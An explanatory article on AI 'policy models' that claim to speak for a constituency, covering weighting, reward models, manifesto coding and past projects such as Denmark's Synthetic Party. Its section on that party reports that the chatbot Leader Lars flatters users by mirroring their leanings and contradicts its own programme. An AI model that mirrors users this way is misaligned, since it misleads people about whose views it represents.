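# Whose preferences a political AI model represents, and how the choice of weights and rules decides it

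## What a political policy model is and which choices shape it

A policy model is an AI model that answers questions about public policy by giving a position on behalf of a stated group of people, called its constituency. The constituency might be the residents of a town, an Indigenous community, or all the adults of a country. Some builders work from party platforms, which are the sets of policies that parties or candidates publish and ask people to vote for as a whole. Others ask citizens what they want, and some combine the two. The best-known examples come from election campaigns and art.

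Most people who encounter AI in politics are not using a policy model but asking an ordinary chatbot about parties and candidates. Before Israel's 2026 election, a quarter of Israelis were considering or intending to use chatbots to decide whom to vote for, according to a survey cited in *Inside the world's first 'AI election'* (Kennedy, 2026). American campaigns have noticed too. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to run for office, says candidates have "an immense amount" of control over what chatbots say about them. Chatbots used this way describe what politicians propose, and a voter can check the description against a manifesto or a voting record. A voter can't check a policy model's output in the same way, because whether "this town wants a lower speed limit" is correct depends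 on whom the builder counted as the town, and how.

Some systems are hard to classify as political policy models. A person who asks a general chatbot whether the state should cap rents may well get an opinion, but nobody has stated whose it is. In August 2025 the British MP Mark Sewards released a chatbot of himself to the public, which stands in for him rather than for the people who elected him. In September 2025 Albania's government appointed an AI system, Diella, as a minister to reduce corruption in public procurement, but Diella has no constituency.

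In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) reviewed projects from roughly the year after GPT-4's release in 2023 and sorted the uses of language models into four roles: summarising what people submit, aggregating their opinions, representing individuals by predicting their judgments, and facilitating discussion. A policy model depends chiefly on aggregation and representation. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions, because people who disagree deeply need a fair and transparent procedure for settling their disagreements. They do see good uses for the models in informal public debate.

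### The steps of building one

1. Name the constituency. "All New Zealanders" and "everyone who wrote to the project" are different groups. A country's adults also include its non-voters, the people entitled to vote who did not.
2. Gather platforms, people's stated preferences, or both. Platforms are public and cheap to collect, but they show what a party offers and not which parts of the offer its voters like. A builder who uses them to speak for voters needs the bundle rule, the assumption that a person wants every policy of the party or candidate they side with.
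3. Set the weights. A weight is how much one person, party or text counts in the combined result. A minor party, meaning one with few votes and usually no seats in parliament, can count in proportion to its votes, as much as a large party, or not at all.
4. Fill in the missing preferences. Imputation means estimating the unknown preferences of some people from those of others. In one Brazilian project that Lazar and Manuali discuss, researchers used survey data from the 2022 election to train language models to predict an individual's political preferences, with a view to letting the models stand in for those people in a collective decision.
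5. Apply an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many differing preferences into one result. Majority voting is the familiar one. It picks from a fixed list of options, whereas a language model can also draft new statements in the hope that more people will accept them.
6. Train the model so that its answers follow the result.
7. Test it, for instance by putting fresh questions to the constituency and to the model and comparing the answers.

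Few projects need all seven steps. Someone who trains a model directly on party manifestos goes from the second step to the sixth, but the steps in between still happen without anyone deciding them. Each manifesto is then, in effect, weighted by its length.

### Base model, fine-tuning and reward model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first set them by training the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast quantity of text. They then train it further on examples and by reinforcement learning, in which some outputs receive higher scores than others. This further training makes the model useful for tasks such as summarising or conversation and teaches it to follow rules of behaviour.

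The base model is the language model before anyone adapts it to a constituency. It may be a raw text predictor or a finished chatbot. Either way, the texts and training that produced it already make some answers to political questions more likely than others.

Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on chosen texts or preferences. In the simplest version, the builder supplies questions with the desired answers, and training gradually adjusts the parameters to make such answers more probable. Suppose one party's manifesto runs to 200 pages and another's to 10. If the builder cuts both into training examples of equal size, the longer manifesto yields twenty times as many, so that party's positions will affect the parameters far more often unless the builder corrects for length.

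Preferences can also enter through comparisons. People look at two answers to the same question and pick the one they like better. A reward model is a second model, trained on many such picks to give every answer a score. In the usual version the scores *r* of two answers *a* and *b* predict how often people will choose the first:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for *a* predicts that about 73 people in 100 will pick it. Further training then makes the language model give high-scoring answers more often. Each answer gets a single score, however much people disagreed about it. When 60 people prefer one answer and 40 the other, the first scores about 0.4 points higher, and training makes the model favour it. A reward model therefore applies an aggregation rule, whether or not its builder meant to choose one.

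### Attempts since 2000

The idea is older than language models. C.U.K.T. (Central Office of Technical Culture), a group of Polish artists, ran a virtual presidential candidate, Wiktoria Cukt, under the slogan "Politicians are unnecessary". Ujazdowski Castle's *C.U.K.T*, a profile of the group by the Warsaw art centre, dates the campaign to 2000, when Poland elected a president, while Culture.pl's *Kanoniczne dzieła sztuki nowych mediów* gives 2001. Internet users could help shape the candidate's views through a program the artists made. According to Culture.pl, she adopted the views of everyone prepared to vote for her. This rule specifies whose views she represents, but not what happens when two supporters want opposite things.

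SAM, the Semantic Analysis Machine, appeared in New Zealand in 2017. Victoria University of Wellington's *Meet the world's first virtual politician* (2017) describes its goal as learning about and representing the views of New Zealanders. The university developed it with the entrepreneur Nick Gerritsen and the software company Touchtech, which was aiming for the 2020 general election and promised that SAM would treat "each and every New Zealander equally". That promise requires giving everyone's views equal weight, which is hard because SAM was to learn from continued discussions with members of the public. The views of a New Zealander who never wrote to it would have no weight unless the makers found a way to estimate them.

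In Japan, Michihito Matsuda brought a humanoid robot into the 2018 mayoral race in Tama, a city in the Tokyo region, arguing that it could listen to residents' requests and evaluate them. A local AI Party followed in 2019. Its "AI Mayor" ran in the town of Manazuru in 2023, came 17th of 56 candidates for governor of Tokyo in 2024 and lost again in Musashimurayama in March 2025. A human nominee of the party won a seat in the Kosaka town assembly in March 2024. The party says it partly relies on AI to find common phrases in city council minutes, which would capture the concerns of sitting councillors better than those of residents.

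Denmark's Synthetic Party, founded in May 2022, is led by a chatbot called Leader Lars. Its founders used texts by minor parties to speak for Danes who do not vote. Fortune (2022) contrasted it with SAM and with Alisa, a chatbot put forward to run against Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018. SAM and Alisa were meant to hold office themselves, whereas humans would carry Leader Lars's proposals.

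Human stand-ins have since become common, largely because electoral law requires them. In 2024 Victor Miller, a library employee in Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran for mayor on behalf of VIC, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Local law bars nonhumans from running, so Miller put his own name forward and said that the chatbot would do "100% of the voting", as Popular Science reported in *AI candidates are running for office*. OpenAI then cut off his access for breaking its rules, so such projects also depend on the company that supplies the base model.

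In 2024, the British businessman Steve Endacott stood for parliament as AI Steve. Euronews (2024) reported that he would attend in person and vote according to feedback from his AI platform. Policies would first need approval from 500 "validators", giving those 500 people a veto over other users' proposals. The Electoral Commission said that the MP would be the elected candidate and not any AI application he chose to use, according to Fox News' *UK parliamentary candidate runs as 'first AI lawmaker' with interactive AI avatar*, so only Endacott's promise would have tied his votes to the platform.

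Since then, AI politicians have appeared in both party politics and galleries. AFP's *Japan political party to install AI leader* (2025) reports that the Path to Rebirth party announced in September 2025 that an AI would replace its departing founder. The party has no platform and lets its members set their own agendas, so it is hard to see what common position its leader could state. Earlier that year, Kunsthal Aarhus' *Synthetic Summit* (2025), an exhibition in Denmark, brought together eight AI parties and virtual politicians, including SAM, Leader Lars, Brazil's Lex AI and a new Wiktoria Cukt.

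One of the original artists relaunched her in 2024. Ujazdowski Castle's *Wiktoria Cukt 2.0* calls the first version a "summator of public opinion" and the second a sovereign digital entity, with the motto "I do not represent. I process. And update." NOMUS (2026), an art museum in Gdańsk, nevertheless bills her as "AI President of Poland" and traces her to 839 conversations at exhibitions in Aarhus, Warsaw and Gdańsk. Gallery visitors, some of them in Denmark, are an odd sample of the Polish public. That may be part of the joke in an artwork, but a builder who meant the title literally would have to explain the choice of sample.

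Members of the Zenú, an Indigenous people, created Gaitana, an AI avatar that appeared in Colombia's congressional election on 8 March 2026. *An AI avatar is running to represent Indigenous voters in Colombia* (Lozada and Chandran) describes it as the digital representation of two Indigenous candidates, one for each chamber. *AI enters politics* (Ynetnews) explains that Colombian law does not let a nonhuman register, so the two humans would have taken the seats and drawn on what participants wanted on each issue. Neither candidate won, and *'Gaitana IA'* (Acosta, 2026) reports under 3,000 votes, less than 2% of those cast for the Indigenous seat. Natalia Aase, a co-founder, told Acosta that Gaitana is not generative AI like ChatGPT and only organises the information that users provide. Even when a system writes nothing of its own, someone must decide whose information to include and how much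 agreement is enough.

### An invented electorate

The effects of such decisions are easier to see in a made-up country of 100 adults. It has six parties and one disputed policy, a basic income, which is a regular, unconditional payment from the state to every person. Parties with less than 5% of the votes get no seats.

| Group | Adults | Share of votes cast | Seats | Basic income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
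| Party A | 30 | 39.5% | yes | opposes |
| Party B | 26 | 34.2% | yes | supports |
| Party C | 11 | 14.5% | yes | opposes |
| Party D | 3 | 3.9% | no | supports |
| Party E | 3 | 3.9% | no | supports |
| Party F | 3 | 3.9% | no | supports |
| Non-voters | 24 | none | no | 16 support, 8 do not |

The nine people who chose D, E or F voted, but they have nobody in parliament.

For the parties, the last column records what each platform contains. A's platform opposes a basic income, but its 30 voters may not all agree, and only the bundle rule attributes that position to all of them. The non-voters have no platform, so the example supplies their views, which a real builder would have to get from a survey or estimate.

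Suppose someone builds a policy model "representing this country" and a user asks it whether the country should introduce a basic income. The builder could have the model represent the parliament, the people who voted, or every adult. The builder could also give each of the country's six parties an equal voice, or have the model report that the country is divided instead of taking a side. All of these options fit the description "representing this country", but they do not all lead to the same answer, so the builder has to choose between them.

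## The Danish Synthetic Party: minor parties' texts used to speak for non-voters

The founders of Denmark's Synthetic Party used minor parties' texts to speak for non-voters and, unusually, left out every party with seats in parliament. They have written at length about their reasoning, so readers can compare it with Danish election results.

### How the founders built it

The artist collective Computer Lars and the MindFuture Foundation, a non-profit for art and technology, started the party. In *Deep Faking in a Flat Reality?*, Staunæs and Herrie name three members of the collective: Asker Bryld Staunæs himself, a philosopher at Aarhus University who usually speaks for the party; the visual artist Benjamin Asger Krog Møller; and the French novelist Marcel Proust, who died in 1922 and whose name is an anagram of "Computer Lars". The Danish state legally recognised the party in April 2022,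 a month before its public launch.

The Local's *Could next party in Danish parliament be led by AI?* (2022) reports that the founders collected everything Denmark's fringe parties had published since 1970, including texts from more than 200 parties. They used these texts to fine-tune models from EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes language models for anyone to download. One program writes policy texts, published on the blogging site Medium, and the other is Leader Lars, a chatbot anyone can talk to on the chat platform Discord. The name is a joke about who holds power, because Denmark has more chief executives called Lars than female chief executives.

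The party's founders decide which of the AI-generated policies it promotes. In TRT World's *Can an AI-led Danish party usher in an age of algorithmic politics?*, Staunæs explains that the AI can quickly produce hundreds of suggestions, and that the founders pick out ideas that break with the usual political imagination. Selecting this way favours novelty, so a conventional demand shared by 150 of the parties would do badly. Even if the texts expressed non-voters' wishes perfectly, the published programme would over-represent the most unusual ones.

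### What the texts include and leave out

Staunæs and Herrie list some of the parties whose publications were used to train the model. Democratic Balance is a conventional party, Purple Front and the Vodka Party are parodies, and Hard Line is on the far right. The Local counts 230 tiny parties in Denmark, including the Synthetic Party, and notes that some exist more to mock or criticise society than to propose policies. A parody manifesto looks like a real one, so unless someone labels the jokes, the model learns them as policies.

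The parties also differ greatly in support. Hard Line won 1.8% of the vote in 2019, while most of the others never appeared on a ballot. Unless the founders corrected for the length of each party's texts, a party's weight depended on how much it had published rather than on its support.

Staunæs told Vice that the party represents the data of all the parties that are trying to get into parliament but have no seat. Leaving out the parties with seats matters at least as much as including the others, because it rules out, before training begins, the possibility that a non-voter agrees with the Social Democrats about pensions or with the liberal party Venstre about tax. Yet many non-voters have probably voted for such parties. Danish turnout fell in 2015 and 2019, and Hansen (2020) calculated in *Valgdeltagelsen ved folketingsvalget 2019* that 132,661 more people would have had to vote in 2019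 to match the turnout of 2011. Some of these missing voters had presumably voted in 2011, when most votes went to parties that won seats, as always in Denmark.

In a later profile, Staunæs adds protest writings and documents from non-voters to the list of training texts. These would be more direct evidence of non-voters' views than another party's manifesto. But people who write political documents and refuse to vote are probably not typical of non-voters.

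### Fifteen per cent, twenty per cent, or somebody else

Accounts of the party differ on whom it speaks for. The Local says it represents the roughly 15% of Danes who did not vote in 2019. Vice puts non-voters at 20%, and TRT World applies that figure to 2019 specifically. Staunæs and Herrie give a range of 15–20%. ZME Science (2022) instead says the party represents supporters of fringe parties that have 20% of the vote but no seats. Those people did vote, and may well be more committed to politics than the average citizen.

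Turnout in Denmark's 2019 election was 84.5%, the Danish news service DKNYT reported, so 15.5% of the electorate did not vote. Electoral Geography's *Denmark. Legislative Election 2019* lists the vote shares of the parties and independents that won no seats: Hard Line had 1.8%, the Christian Democrats 1.7%, the party of the businessman Klaus Riskær Pedersen 0.8% and independents 0.1%. Together they received 4.4% of the votes, which came from about 3.7% of the electorate.

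Denmark voted again on 24 March 2026. According to official totals reproduced by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that collects election data, 3,614,272 of the 4,303,429 registered voters cast votes, leaving 689,157 non-voters. Twelve parties won seats, and everyone else on the ballot shared about 0.07% of the vote.

| Share of the Danish electorate | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
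| Did not vote | 15.5% | 16.0% |
| Voted for a party or candidate that won no seat | about 3.7% | about 0.06% |
| Both groups together | about 19% | about 16% |

The 20% figure matches neither group. It is close to the two groups' combined share in 2019, which may be its origin, although someone may have rounded up. ZME Science's version is more than four times too high. The difference between the groups also matters in practice, because a policy model for people whose party won no seat would have lost nearly all its constituency in 2026, while a model for non-voters would have gained a little.

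### From minor parties to non-voters

The Local reported that the Synthetic Party believes non-voters stayed away in 2019 because none of the traditional parties appealed to them. Staunæs makes a stronger claim in a project statement published by Aarhus University, that non-voters "per definition" do not have their party on the ballot. If so, the texts of parties outside parliament seem like the natural place to find non-voters' views.

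But people can abstain even when a party suits them. They may be ill or abroad on election day, content with any likely government, or convinced that one vote changes nothing. Saying that non-voters lack a suitable party by definition avoids the factual question of how many abstain for each reason.

The 2019 ballot also offered Hard Line, the Christian Democrats and Klaus Riskær Pedersen's party, and the non-voters chose none of them. Some may have liked one of these parties but seen no point in supporting it, since a Danish party normally needs 2% of the vote to share in the seats. It would take a survey to find out how many. Turnout also fell slightly between 2019 and 2026, even though the number of Danish parties winning seats rose from ten to twelve. This is weak evidence against the Synthetic Party's explanation, because much else changed in those seven years.

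The texts come from minor parties, whose typical founder, Staunæs told Vice, has formed a political vision of their own but lacks the money or resources to realise it. Such a person is among the most politically engaged people in the country. Many of the texts are also old, and a manifesto from 1975 was written before any Dane now under fifty was born.

In the invented electorate of 100 adults, the minor parties D, E and F all support a basic income, and so do 16 of the 24 non-voters. A model trained on those three parties' platforms would produce answers in favour of it, and most non-voters would agree with them. But the answers would be the same if all 24 non-voters opposed the policy, because the training data included nothing about them.

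Minor parties and non-voters may still agree on some subjects. For example, the Synthetic Party proposes a lottery that would replace all members of parliament with randomly chosen citizens every month. Staunæs traced this proposal to the many minor parties that discuss direct democracy and are tired of representative democracy. People who do not vote could easily be tired of it too, so the lottery is more likely than most of the programme to reflect what they want, though confirming this would require asking them.

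### What came out

The party's best-known policy is a universal basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, about $13,700 at the time and more than double the average Danish salary. Paying it to everyone on the 2026 electoral register would cost about 5.2 trillion kroner a year, while Denmark's entire economy produces roughly 3 trillion. Any sizeable group of Danes, voters or not, seems unlikely to have chosen this sum. The party's other proposals include a jointly owned public internet and IT sector, and an eighteenth UN Sustainable Development Goal on how humans and AI should live together.

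Leader Lars did not reliably support the programme it was supposed to lead. When Discord users pressed it about the basic income, it said that the state would pay through taxation, that the tax increase would depend on the economy, and that the income should cover food, shelter and clothing, with the exact amount varying (Hearing, 2022, *A.I. chatbot is leading a Danish political party and setting its policies*). An income that covers basic needs is a recognisable position in the debate, but it is far below the programme's 100,000 kroner a month. On the war in Ukraine, the chatbot said Denmark should support both Russia and Ukraine.

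Staunæs accepts the contradictions. He told Vice that synthesis amplifies tendencies within a large pool of opinions, and that any contradictions in the result may be interesting. This fairly describes a language model trained on such texts, since the wording of a question influences which of their many positions the model expresses. The founders did not add an aggregation rule to decide which position prevails. Supporting both sides in a war may therefore be a blend that none of the 200 parties advocated.

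Staunæs and Herrie write that the party's chatbot, Leader Lars, is built for personal engagement and mirrors the leanings of whoever is talking to it, and that "whatever can be prompted will function as a policy". They call this mirroring sycophantism, the tendency of a model to match its user's beliefs, and attribute it to training on human feedback. (The model they cite, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, was released without such training, so the chatbot may have moved to another model by the time they wrote.) Every reader of the programme texts on Medium sees the same contradictory positions, but a left-wing and a right-wing user of the chatbot can each come away believing that Denmark's non-voters agree with them.

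Conversations with the chatbot also affected its later versions. Staunæs told Vice in 2022 that what people around the world type to the AI goes into a dataset for further fine-tuning, so every user partly develops it. If a visitor from Colombia argues for a policy and the chatbot agrees, the exchange can become training text in favour of that policy. Staunæs and Herrie concede that the party's policy is therefore shaped by a highly international group of foreign citizens who cannot vote in Denmark. Danish non-voters, by contrast, have the right to vote and chose not to use it.

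### Signatures, elections and exhibitions

A new party needs about 20,000 voters' signatures to stand for the Danish parliament. The Synthetic Party had four in August 2022 and eleven that October, and it was not on the ballot when Denmark voted on 1 November. It had 21 by December 2023, according to Aarhus University's *CLAI talks* (2023). Staunæs and Herrie reported ten signatures in 2024, and 29 members on the party's Discord server. The party was missing from the ballot again in March 2026, when signatures from about 3% of that year's non-voters could have qualified it.

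These numbers are weak evidence of what non-voters think of the policies, since people who don't vote are unlikely to sign a declaration for a party few of them have heard of. Staunæs and Herrie go further and argue that so few signatures "quite adequately" reflect the apathy of the people the party represents. By that reasoning, no result could count against the party's claim to represent non-voters, because 20,000 signatures would have shown that they wanted the party and ten show that it resembles them. Staunæs himself says the truth of his theory of representation is uncoupled from electoral results.

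The party has had more success in galleries. Its founders organised the Synthetic Summit at Kunsthal Aarhus from 28 February to 13 April 2025. At a one-day congress on 1 March, human delegates and their AI systems worked on a joint resolution, while NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about a set of documents, collected contributions throughout the sessions. According to Staunæs's *Scripting the Spectacle* (2026), OpenAI's research tool Deep Research generated a 75-minute play for the closing performance that morning, using texts from the summit's website. The performers read it for the first time on stage. Leader Lars has since been exhibited in Warsaw, where Ujazdowski Castle's *Leader Lars of the Synthetic Party* still gives its aim as expressing the views of the 20% who do not vote.

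### The founders' own account

Staunæs calls the party a "techno-social sculpture" and its campaign "electoral guerrilla theater". He calls its method algorithmic representation, which means using a model trained on texts from outside parliament to express positions that rarely count in official portrayals of the people. Aarhus University's announcement of his 2023 talk says the result is not a copy of the people's voice. It also says the party cannot aim to turn non-voters into voters, but acknowledges their choice not to take part and gives it a form.

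The project has done well by these aims. According to the announcement, it has had more than 500 media citations, a large number for a party with 21 signatures. In February 2024 *The Guardian* illustrated an article on deepfakes and elections with a photograph of Joe Biden overlaid with one of the party's Discord chats. In that chat Computer Lars asks the bot that stands for the party's members what they wish for, and it replies, "Only to be taken seriously." Staunæs also argues that grotesque distortions reveal more about representation than polished parliamentary rituals do. On this view, proposing an unaffordable basic income is part of the work, because it makes people ask how any party decides on a programme in the public's name.

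However, the founders also made a literal claim. In 2022 Staunæs told AFP that the programme represented "the political visions of the everyday person", and the press reported that an AI spoke for a fifth of the country. If the distortions are the point, the output cannot also be evidence of what non-voters want. A builder who copies the method for a practical purpose makes the same literal claim and cannot defend the distortions as art.

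In *Synthetic Chamber*, Staunæs and Malý have since proposed basing algorithmic representation on deliberative data, which records people discussing an issue, and on several AI agents that give reasons to one another. A model could then use what non-voters said instead of inferring their views from other people's manifestos, provided that non-voters take part in the discussions.

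## Turning party platforms into positions and training data

The founders of the Synthetic Party gave their model raw text and relied on training to extract each party's positions. Two older and tidier methods are to label every sentence of a platform by topic and to record each party's answers to the same list of statements. Suppose Party B, in the invented electorate, publishes the sentence "We will pay every adult 800 euros a month, whatever they earn." Each method turns this sentence into different data.

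### Labelling sentences by topic

The best-known labelling effort is the Manifesto Project, which researchers started in the late 1970s and now run from the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. They treat a manifesto as a party's only authoritative statement of policy. Trained coders split each manifesto into quasi-sentences, which each express one political idea, and assign each quasi-sentence one of 56 main codes. Some codes come in opposing pairs. In the Manifesto Research Group's *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes* (2025), code 101 covers favourable mentions of countries with which the party's country has a special relationship, and code 102 covers negative ones. The project then reports the percentage of each manifesto that falls under each code, for instance 8% on expanding the welfare state and 1% on limiting it.

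Researchers then combine the percentages into a position. The project's left-right index, as Caliskan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Using Generative AI to Calculate Party Positions*, explain, is the sum of the right-wing percentages minus the sum of the left-wing ones. For single issues, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding*, use a ratio instead, where *R* and *L* are the percentages on the two sides:

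$$\text{position} = \log(R + 0.5) - \log(L + 0.5)$$

Subtraction makes a party look more extreme when it writes more about an issue, while the ratio mostly doesn't. If the party in the example writes twice as much about welfare in the same proportions, 16% and 2%, its score doubles from −7 to −14 with subtraction but only moves from −1.7 to −1.9 with the ratio.

Party B's sentence would probably be coded as "Welfare State Expansion", along with its sentences about pensions and home care. A builder with only the percentages could see that B writes a lot about welfare, but not that it wants a basic income. Attia and Chudziak (2026) point out in *Knowing Which, Not How Much* that the percentages measure how much a party writes about an issue, not its stance, so a low number can mean indifference or agreement too obvious to mention. They also found that the "Economic Goals" code behaves opposite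 to its name. The code is a leftover category for general economic statements, so a party with a detailed economic programme scores low on it.

The labels are noisy. *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos* (Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit, 2012) reports that nearly every manifesto is coded only once, by one person. When several trained coders labeled the same text for the study, reliability was typically between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement.

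Language models do not yet reproduce the human labels well either. In *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, Li and Fang (2026) asked eight models to code quasi-sentences from 513 manifestos in 48 countries. The four stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, chose the same code as the human coder for 31–48% of the sentences and the right policy domain, out of seven, for 53–65%. ManifestoBERTa, a much smaller model that the Manifesto Project trained on its own labelled sentences, reached 52% on a separate subset. The test was hard because the sample over-represented rare codes, and the models saw each sentence on its own and used little or no reasoning. Perfect agreement isn't possible anyway. In 590 cases the same sentence occurred more than once in a manifesto, and in 161 of them the coders gave it different codes, though the context may sometimes justify that.

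Errors of this kind can shift a party's position in a predictable direction, toward the centre. When a model wrongly assigns some of a right-wing party's sentences to left-wing and neutral codes, the difference between the party's right-wing and left-wing totals shrinks. Caliskan and colleagues had five older models label 140,432 pieces of text from American, British and German manifestos, and the resulting left-right scores were on average 73.64% less extreme than those from human coders.

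### Answers to a fixed list of statements

A voting advice application is a questionnaire that compares a user's answers on policy statements with the parties' answers. *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 countries have had at least one. People used Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), about 26 million times during the 2025 federal election.

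A team of about 20 voters aged 18 to 26 drafted 80 to 100 statements for that election from manifestos and media coverage, according to deutschland.de's *Bundestag election* (2025). All 29 parties on the ballot then answered them and gave reasons. Political scientists check such answers and ask a party to revise any that don't fit, according to *In use millions of times* by 3pc, the agency that designed the website. The team kept 38 statements, preferring those on which the parties disagreed.

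The output is a grid of 29 parties by 38 statements, with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" in each cell. If one of the statements supports a basic income, Party B's sentence becomes "agree". The grid records Party B's stance, which the topic codes did not, but it drops the amount of 800 euros. The Synthetic Party, which proposes 100,000 kroner a month, would therefore get the same "agree".

A party must answer even when its manifesto doesn't mention the issue, so "neutral" may mean a compromise, a divided party or no policy at all. The answers come only from the parties themselves, as bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 geht online* (2025) notes, and a party that knows millions of voters will see its answer has a reason to choose the popular one.

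The grid also doesn't record how important each position is to a party. bpb's *Wie funktioniert der Wahl-O-Mat?* explains that users can make a statement count double, but a party's 38 answers don't show which positions it would give up in coalition talks. And because the team selects statements that parties disagree on, a policy that all 29 parties support is unlikely to make the list. A policy model trained only on the grid would therefore learn very little about what German parties agree on.

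Builders can also have a language model fill in the grid from manifestos. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), the researchers gave a model each party's programme, told it to imagine being the party's official director, and had it answer each policy question with 1 for agreement, 0 for disagreement or 2 for unknown. They settled the rare inconsistent answers by reading the relevant passages themselves. Their grid has blanks where a party is silent. This is more faithful to the platform than a forced answer, but the builder then has to decide whether to treat a blank as abstention, opposition or a missing value to estimate.

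### How well language models place parties

A third option, between counting sentences and recording a plain "agree", is to have a model read everything a manifesto contains on an issue and place the party on a scale. Benoit and colleagues tested this on 235 manifestos in 21 languages, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model first wrote an English summary of 300 to 400 words on one issue. All three then scored every summary from 1 to 7, or returned "NA" if it contained no clear position, once with worked examples and once without. This gave up to 18 scores per manifesto and issue, and the researchers compared the averages with surveys of country experts.

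A correlation of 1 would mean that models and experts agree perfectly on the parties' relative positions. Experts don't agree perfectly with each other, so Benoit and colleagues repeatedly split a pool of experts in two and correlated the two halves' ratings.

| Issue | Models with experts | Experts with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and public services | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Social lifestyle | 0.92 | 0.91 |
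| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| European integration | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Decentralisation | 0.49 | 0.78 |

The models did about as well as a second panel of experts would have on five of the six issues. The figures for the environment and decentralisation are less stable than the others. In another run, three months apart, they were 0.76 and 0.40.

The failure on decentralisation seems to come from the manifestos. Nearly all of them favour giving power to regions, while the experts, who draw on everything they know about a party, place parties across the whole scale. Benoit and colleagues conclude that parties play down centralising positions, and to a lesser extent anti-environmental ones, for strategic reasons. A policy model built from platforms will therefore repeat the published position, even if it reads the text accurately. That is the right result for a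 builder who wants to represent what a party tells voters, but not for one who wants to predict what the party would do in office.

The "NA" scores show how often platforms are silent or unclear. The models returned "NA" for 31% of immigration scores but only 6% of environment scores. With summaries by Claude, 42% of the immigration scores were missing, compared with 24% with summaries by GPT-4o. GPT-4o tended to note that the manifesto did not mention the subject and then infer a position from the party's general ideology. A builder who uses such a model gets fewer gaps in the data, but some of the positions are guesses.

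All of this requires giving the model the platform text. Attia and Chudziak asked seven models about eight Japanese and South Korean parties from memory. When asked which of four parties put the most emphasis on an issue, the models were right 58% of the time, against 22% for always naming the same party. When asked to place one party on a four-level scale of emphasis, they were right 22% of the time, while answering "not a stated priority" to every question would have scored 38%. Accuracy rose to 96% when the prompt contained the parties' true levels. So a builder shouldn't use a chatbot's recall of a party's priorities as data.

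### Training on the text, and length as a hidden weight

A builder can also fine-tune a model directly on the platforms, without first turning them into positions. The training data then includes Party B's full sentence, with the 800 euros and the tone. The trained model can answer questions that no list contains, such as whether prisoners should receive the income. But nobody can look up the cell that an answer came from, or tell from the answer whether the platform addresses the question. When it doesn't, the model still produces a fluent answer, based on neighbouring passages or on whatever the base model learned earlier.

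The earlier example of a 200-page and a 10-page manifesto showed that length acts as a weight. How large a weight follows from the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts the next word badly and that training reduces. For pooled text, the average loss per word is

$$L = \sum_{p} \frac{n_p}{N}\, L_p$$

where $n_p$ is the number of words from party *p*, *N* is the number of words from all parties, and $L_p$ is the average loss on that party's text. (Models actually count tokens, but the argument is the same.) A party with 4% of the votes and 20% of the words supplies 20% of the signal, so each of its voters counts five times as much as the average voter. A party with 40% of the votes and 20% of the words gets half the weight its votes would give it.

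A party's share of the training signal does not exactly match its influence on the model, because text the model already predicts well changes it little, and base models are more familiar with some parties than others. Still, differences in text length are large enough to be a concern. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) compared how well models predict different parties' texts. It found very different text lengths in every language and had to balance its samples before making the comparison.

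To remove the effect, the builder replaces $n_p/N$ with a chosen share $q_p$. For each training example, the builder picks party $p$ with probability $q_p$, then picks a passage from that party's text. Equal sampling sets $q_p$ to one divided by the number of parties, and sampling by votes sets it to the party's vote share. A cap uses at most a fixed amount of text from each party, so shorter texts are used in full.

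Parliamentary speeches show how much a party's share can differ between these rules. In *ParliaBench*, Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025) fine-tuned five models on 447,778 speeches given in the British parliament between 2015 and 2022. The Conservatives gave 58.9% of them, Labour 24.3% and the Greens 0.4%. The table shows the share each of the seven parties would have under each rule, leaving out independents, bishops and other non-party groups. It uses votes from the 2019 general election and a cap of 20,000 speeches.

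| Party | Speeches as they are | Equal sampling | By votes | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 61.2% | 14.3% | 45.9% | 22.0% |
| Labour | 25.3% | 14.3% | 33.7% | 22.0% |
| Scottish National Party | 5.5% | 14.3% | 4.1% | 22.0% |
| Liberal Democrats | 5.5% | 14.3% | 12.1% | 22.0% |
| Democratic Unionist Party | 1.5% | 14.3% | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Plaid Cymru | 0.5% | 14.3% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Greens | 0.5% | 14.3% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

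The Scottish National Party and the Liberal Democrats gave almost exactly the same number of speeches in parliament, although three times as many people voted for the Liberal Democrats. The Greens' share of the speeches is about a sixth of their share of the votes. Only members of parliament can speak there, so the amount of text a party produces depends on how many seats it has. A builder who trains a model on speeches therefore carries over any mismatch between votes and seats that the electoral system created.

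Each remedy has a drawback. To sample parties equally without repeating speeches, the builder would have to cut every party down to the Greens' 1,992 speeches and discard 97% of the data. The alternative is to repeat each Green speech about 132 times for every pass through the Conservative ones. Only three people gave the Green speeches, so the model might mostly learn how those three people talk. Sampling by votes makes the model follow the electorate but gives it few examples of minor parties' positions. A cap requires less repetition, but its level is arbitrary, and a cap of 20,000 gives the Scottish National Party as much weight as the Conservatives.

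Koniaris and colleagues required at least 1,000 speeches per affiliation, which cut the number of affiliations from 28 to 11 and gave the other 17 a weight of zero. This made training more stable, but such a rule tends to exclude minor parties.

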